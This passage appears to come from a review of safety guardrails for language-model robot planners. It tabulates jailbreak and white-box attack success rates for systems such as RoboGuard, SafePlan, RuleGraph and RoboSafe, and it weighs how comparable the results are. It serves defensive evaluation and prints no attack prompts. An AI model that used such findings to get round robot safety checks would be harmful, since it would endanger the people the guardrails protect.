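|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | fixed LTL rules | no published attack found | none | none |
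| SELP | LTL formula from the user's command | no published attack found | none | none |
| LogicGuard | LTL rules learned from past runs | none reported | none | none |
| Plain judge | language model | white-box | ASR 5.71% | 70 attacks |
| RoboGuard, re-test | LTL specification and automaton | white-box | ASR 10.00% | 70 attacks |
| SafePlan | screening, then checks against generated conditions | white-box | ASR 8.57% | 70 attacks |
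| RuleGraph | language-model judges at several stages | white-box | ASR 0% | 70 attacks |
| RoboSafe, own test | generated code | one fixed jailbreak | 5.22% of hazardous instructions carried out | about 900 runs |
| RoboSafe, Wang and colleagues | generated code | five attacks aimed at the planner | hazard success rate 5.75% | about 300 runs per attack |
| AuthGuard-R | signed mission and safety gate | loop that saw the planner's responses | no unauthorised action accepted | 109 unauthorised actions in 240 trials |

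The four white-box results are comparable in most respects. Taheri and colleagues used the same instructions, robot functions and language model in all four tests, and each attacker could see the internal decisions of the system it was attacking. If RuleGraph and RoboGuard were equally strong, chance would produce a gap as large as 0 against 7 successes about one time in 75. The figure is about one in 35 for RuleGraph and SafePlan, and about one in eight for RuleGraph and the plain judge, so the last gap is less certain.

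These figures again do not account for the grouping of the instructions. An outside test with a larger attack budget would be more convincing, particularly since RuleGraph's designers had a strong incentive to tune their own system well.

RoboSafe's hazard success rate is directly comparable only with those of the other guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested, including RoboGuard's 23.85 percent. The attackers in those tests knew nothing about the guardrail, and the comparison also has to account for the safe tasks that RoboSafe prevented. RoboSafe's own test produced a similar figure, 5.22 percent, but used different planners and a single template. AuthGuard-R's result isn't comparable with any of the others because it counts unauthorised actions, most of which would have hurt nobody.

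RoboGuard is the only temporal-logic checker in the table with a white-box result, so its results can't show how well temporal logic in general holds up against informed attackers. A system with the same kind of automaton but a better source of formulas might do much better.
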